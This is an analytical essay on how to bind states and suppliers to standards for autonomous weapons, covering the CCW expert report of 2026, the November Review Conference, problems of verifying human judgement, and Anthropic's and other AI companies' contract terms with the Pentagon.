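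Investigators trying to find out what to fix need people to admit mistakes, which they won't do if prosecutors can use what they say. After aircraft accidents, the American military already runs a safety investigation, which can protect witnesses' statements, and a separate legal investigation. The same arrangement would suit autonomous weapons. Both teams should get the weapon's logs, so that protecting statements does not also hide evidence of a crime.

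The duty to repair should go to whoever can make the change, even if that person did nothing wrong. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Palantir's Maven software since Minab, according to The Yeshiva World. It can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. But it still can't correct outdated entries in the military's official databases, so the people who maintain those databases have at least as much to fix as Palantir does.

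Repairs can also be reversed. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and others, the Pentagon adopted a plan that included adding specialists in civilian harm to its commands. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, no such specialists assessed the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. When officials reopen the approval of an autonomous weapon, they could make each repair a condition of using it. Cutting the team that checks for schools would then suspend the approval, just as removing a safety function from the software would.

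## Making the standard binding on states and suppliers

An army that caps its error rates, tests its weapons and investigates its mistakes binds only itself. It can usually drop those rules whenever it likes, and its enemies may have looser rules or none. A treaty can extend a standard to the states that join it. Customary law, which forms when most states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, can also bind states that never signed anything, but it usually takes years to form, and a state that objects from the start may escape it. A standard can also reach weapons makers through export rules, purchase contracts and their own terms of sale.

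States have mostly tried to negotiate a treaty within the CCW, which has 128 members. The convention has separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol even though it wouldn't have to join it.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's group of experts had three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", a phrase deliberately left open to allow either a treaty or guidelines. It finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its report is dated 4 September because the Chair had told delegates that they would count the overrun as part of that day.

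The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a few days later in a session recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that a weapon's use complies with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and describe how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. Other elements cover responsibility and accountability.

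None of this is binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey stated for the record that even the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so by its interpretation a paragraph on legal reviews might add nothing to its duties.

The report is weaker in several places than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

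| Subject | Earlier drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrower |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
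| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent in December 2025, present in July 2026 | References removed |

Human Rights Watch describes the applicable law as "only" international humanitarian law. The Chair's summary suggests a slightly broader body of law, because human rights law also applies in armed conflict to some extent. The difference could matter to families seeking a remedy, but it doesn't change what an attacker must do to tell soldiers from civilians.

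The Chair explained on 3 September why he had dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to another United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the subject for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

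### Reversing "judgement" and "control"

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to make a weapon's use and effects lawful. Reordering this as "control and human judgement" makes it unclear whether "human" applies to "control".

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows why the wording mattered to delegates. Israel said the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over a weapon, when people can also exercise judgement through its design, mission planning and activation. Britain supported the change because direct action by a person is only one of the many ways armies control their forces. Pakistan objected that "control" by itself might suggest a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical, but would accept the new order if the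 rest of the text preserved the substance.

The delegates disagreed more seriously about timing. The Chair had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan pointed out that a state could satisfy this paragraph by making the determination in good faith before launch, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

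If an aid convoy enters a valley that a drone is already searching, the commander's check before launch might still satisfy the Chair's proposal, but Ireland's would require a way to stop the drone. Norway suggested a compromise under which people must be able to act on a judgement whenever the law requires them to make one, including when circumstances change. This seems the best version because it covers cases like the convoy without ruling out air defence.

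The ICRC took a similar view in the debate, saying that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The Chair had been asking about this since at least 2025, when he invited states to consider whether direct control during target selection and engagement was always necessary, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

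The word "context-appropriate" was meant to let the human role vary with the weapon and the setting. The Chair's proposal that week moved this idea into a separate paragraph on the factors people should consider. States that wanted flexibility therefore lost little when the word was dropped from the main phrase, but states that wanted a firm human role lost more, because the new phrase is easier to satisfy with controls built into the machine.

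Delegates also disagreed about whether limits on targets, area and duration were compulsory. The ICRC said all were necessary, even if their details varied. Israel and several others saw them as examples from which a state might choose. Norway praised an introductory sentence that avoided calling them either mandatory or optional. Such ambiguity helps diplomats finish a report, but it postpones the argument until someone tries to apply the text.

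### What the cuts mean for an agreed risk standard

The four words the experts removed refer to different protections. A reliable weapon rarely makes mistakes, and a predictable one behaves in the field as it did in tests. People can find out why an explainable weapon selected a target, and investigators can use a traceable weapon's records to reconstruct what happened.

Reliability comes closest to a limit on wrongful killings. Suppose one in six of a weapon's attacks is wrong, wherever an army uses it. The weapon is predictable, and with good records it is traceable, but it isn't reliable. An army could fully understand its anticipated effects and still use it. The general rules of IHL would forbid many of those attacks, but none of the surviving elements, as the Chair summarised them, makes the error rate itself a reason not to use the weapon.

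As the ICRC described it, the July draft required a weapon's functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The deleted words set no numerical threshold, so one state could have allowed one error in 100 and another only one in 10,000. But each would have needed some threshold and some evidence, and negotiators could later have added a minimum number of trials or a duty to report failed tests. Without that wording, they first have to agree that the text should mention reliability at all.

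The Chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not think the terms were agreed language under IHL or had a shared meaning. He tried to keep them by explaining what each required. The objection has some force for explainability, because engineers disagree about what counts as explaining a neural network's output. It is weaker for reliability, which engineers measure routinely. The United States already requires its own military AI to be reliable, so if it opposed this word, it was probably objecting to an international obligation.

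A smaller group could agree on a standard sooner. If five allies bought the same launcher-hunting drone, they could adopt one test plan and one maximum error rate, and refuse delivery of any version that failed. The standard would bind only the five and their supplier, but it would give later negotiators a working example and might spread if other buyers wanted to operate with those allies.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

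The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, more than half of its membership. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, campaigners gave a figure of 98, which included states merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

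In the CCW, a majority cannot overrule a state that objects. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports from Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. The other countries continued talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the final hours, countries that wanted binding rules softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

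On 21 November, negotiators announced a deal under which the group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The word "elaborate" allows states that want a treaty to treat the coming meetings as drafting sessions, while states that don't can insist that they never agreed to negotiate one.

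The new mandate goes further than the previous one because it requires the experts to produce an instrument, not just its elements. Switzerland, which presided, called it a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

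### Why states disagree

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published in ThePrint in March. Washington prefers voluntary norms, which would let it keep the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09 and change its policy as the technology changes. Russia says that it has seen no convincing argument for preventive bans and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also wants the CCW, where it has a veto, to remain the only forum.

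Russia makes the same claim as Arkin about reducing harm, but without the comparative tests he insists on. The American concern about fixing rules too early is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to technical details. A duty to test a weapon in realistic conditions should still be relevant after the software improves.

China welcomed the experts' report and says it supports developing rules by consensus. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, fitting an off switch would exempt it. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls China's commitment to human control rhetorical, with ample room for interpretation. China may want to keep its options open while its rivals develop their weapons, though it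 has not said so.

Turkey is wary of new obligations and wants a framework that records where states agree instead of a binding treaty. It also insisted that the report should not restrict legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey makes armed drones, so it clearly has a commercial interest, but other exporters presumably do too.

Britain, France and Germany are in between. Britain told the preparatory meeting that it wanted to preserve the consensus and agree a new mandate with broad support. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting binding rules. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The French idea is attractive because states could bind themselves to principles that change slowly and put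 test methods in guidelines that experts revise every year. However, states that object to reliability requirements would push those requirements into the non-binding part.

Austria wants a binding protocol because it fears that countries will otherwise interpret the standard differently. It warned in September that more discussion alone would not settle the questions left open after ten years of talks. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons, called the experts' report a solid foundation. Peru had joined other Latin American and Caribbean governments in 2023 in calling for a binding treaty.

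The ICRC wanted members to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It accepted the July draft as a starting point but considers it inadequate without bans on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also urged states to begin negotiating on the experts' text, and later criticised the November mandate for delaying such bans. Both want states to act before the weapons become common.

Outside the CCW, most governments have voted for negotiations as a goal. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/57, which called on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". More than 160 states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Such resolutions aren't binding, but no single state can block them.

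### A treaty without the main military powers

States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and, through the General Assembly, for nuclear weapons in 2017. Trade in anti-personnel mines largely stopped, even among states that had not joined the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has accepted the nuclear ban.

A ban on autonomous weapons would give some protection even if the states that deploy them didn't join, because members' own forces would follow it and their companies might stop supplying parts. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* goes too far in arguing that such a ban "produces no protection". But members may leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved in 2025 to withdraw from the mine ban because of Russia, which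 had never joined it.

Suppose states outside a strict treaty carry out 90% of all autonomous engagements, and the treaty halves wrongful engagements by its members. The world total of wrongful engagements would fall by only 5%. A weaker text that every state accepted, and that cut wrongful engagements by 10% everywhere, would prevent twice as many. But if the weaker text merely repeats the law that states already claim to follow, it may prevent none. The strict treaty could also influence states outside it, and would match the weaker text if it reduced their wrongful engagements by about 6%.

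A weak text is worth having only if it makes armies do something new. According to a Lieber Institute post, the experts' final report does little more than reiterate existing international humanitarian law, which is a poor sign. A duty to test each software version and disclose the number of trials would be modest, but it would change more than another statement that the law applies. If states cannot agree even on that in the talks by 2028, those that want a treaty will have little to lose by writing one elsewhere.

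States have some reason to try the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first. Two more years of talks might produce a treaty that Britain, France and Germany could join, and their membership would bring in several large arms exporters. But armies will field more of these weapons in the meantime, and the crews, manufacturers and generals involved with each one will want to keep it.

### Why a rule about judgement is hard to verify

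Arms inspectors usually look for objects, such as missile launchers they can count from a satellite or chemicals they can sample at a plant. A rule that a person must exercise judgement is harder to inspect because it concerns what somebody knew and considered before an attack. Two physically identical drones can differ only in a software setting, and an inspector who finds the setting correct cannot know whether it will be changed later.

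Records help less than they seem to because, as another Lieber Institute post puts it, a human approval "records authorization" but doesn't establish that the commander understood the recommendation. States are also unwilling to show their software to rivals, as Turkey's statement about source code shows, and some of that secrecy is legitimate.

Random inspection of attack records could catch widespread violations. If 1% of a state's attacks had no proper human review and inspectors could always recognise this, they would miss the problem about 37% of the time with a sample of 100 records and about 5% with a sample of 300. But inspectors would depend on the state to hand over a complete set, and it could leave out the worst cases or write the records after the attacks.

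The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in 2013. An army would keep its own records and give an outside body only a cryptographic code computed from each one. The code reveals nothing about the record's contents, but an altered record would produce a different code. If an attack later looked suspicious, the army could release the record of it and the outside body could check that record against the code. This would make it very difficult to forge a record later, but it would not expose a record that was false from the start or an attack that nobody recorded.

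Physical evidence can help show whether a state has broken some rules. The lack of antennas in the wreckage of Russian drones in Ukraine would be stronger evidence of a breach of a rule requiring a way to stop the weapon in flight than of a rule on human judgement. It would not prove a breach of the judgement rule, since somebody might have chosen the target before launch. This is a good reason to write treaty rules about equipment, records and time limits as well as judgement.

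A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. No inspectors check whether soldiers spare the wounded, but armies train soldiers to do so and courts sometimes punish those who don't. Weak verification is a bigger problem when a state thinks following the rule would make it lose a battle. It will then want more than the enemy's promise that its drones attack only with human permission.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

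A supplier can restrict a weapon without a treaty by refusing to sell its products for certain uses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, tried this with the US government. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but it did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept them.

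Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he defended the limit on them because he considered the most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems. His position is closer to Arkin's than to Heyns's, because better evidence could in principle remove his objection.

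The Pentagon said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. But Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select targets without further human input, so American policy had not already ruled out the use the two sides were arguing over.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label normally applies to suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to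 suspend a separate designation made under a different law. As a result, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies that spring, but not on Pentagon contracts. Both decisions were interim, so neither settled whether a government may penalise a supplier in this way.

### Other companies' terms

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's declaration. The agreement's published terms bar the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That clause alone would not stop an autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved under the directive, even though it sounds like Anthropic's limit.

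OpenAI also relied on practical limits. It would run the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff, and would not install them on weapons. The cloud-only limit probably restricts autonomous weapons more than the clause does, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre. That restriction would end if a later contract allowed the models to run on military hardware.

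A government with several suppliers can usually find one whose terms suit it. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In April 2026, The Information reported that a new Google agreement with the Pentagon discouraged autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but gave the company no veto over lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses.

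These limits also don't cover most of the software that matters for autonomous weapons. The program that recognises a truck from a drone is usually a small specialised model, which an arms company can train itself or build from software that anyone can download. The limits also don't stop a large model from recommending targets to people. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven had used Claude to help propose and rank targets in Iran. Under Anthropic's terms, that use didn't count as a fully autonomous weapon because a person made the decision, however little time they had.

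### Whether a company should limit a government's use of force

The best argument for letting a company set limits is that it often knows its product's weaknesses before the buyer does. Suppliers normally have a financial reason to exaggerate reliability, so when one turns down a contract, saying its product makes too many mistakes, an army should want to hear it. A company is also free to decline work that its owners and staff consider wrong, and a contract can set a limit years before states agree on a treaty.

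However, voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Most people might like a company's limits today, but a new owner could change them. Soldiers also need equipment they can rely on. If a supplier could switch off a targeting system during a battle because its lawyers objected to an order, people might die while the supplier and the military argued. And if a careful company withdraws, a careless one may take over the work, which could put the civilians the first company hoped to protect in more danger.

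These objections apply most strongly to a supplier that keeps a veto after delivery, and much less to one that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy elsewhere. The Pentagon can reasonably reject Anthropic's terms. It is harder to defend using a security designation to punish the company for offering them, since other suppliers may learn not to disclose that their products are unreliable.

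Supplier limits would also be more useful if outsiders could tell when the limits should end. A company that says only "not reliable enough" gives no error rate, so it could keep its limit forever or drop it when it needs money. The company could instead say that it will reconsider the limit after independent testers show, under stated conditions, fewer than one wrongful selection in 1,000 encounters with civilians. Tests could then partly settle what would otherwise be a dispute about who has authority.

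Governments can also use purchase contracts to bind the companies that build drones that select targets. A contract can require a company to hand over the results of every failed test, report faults found by other customers and preserve each software version for investigators. It can let the government withhold payment until the weapon passes its tests and claim damages if the company concealed a fault. A government can include these terms in its next contract without waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce an agreement.
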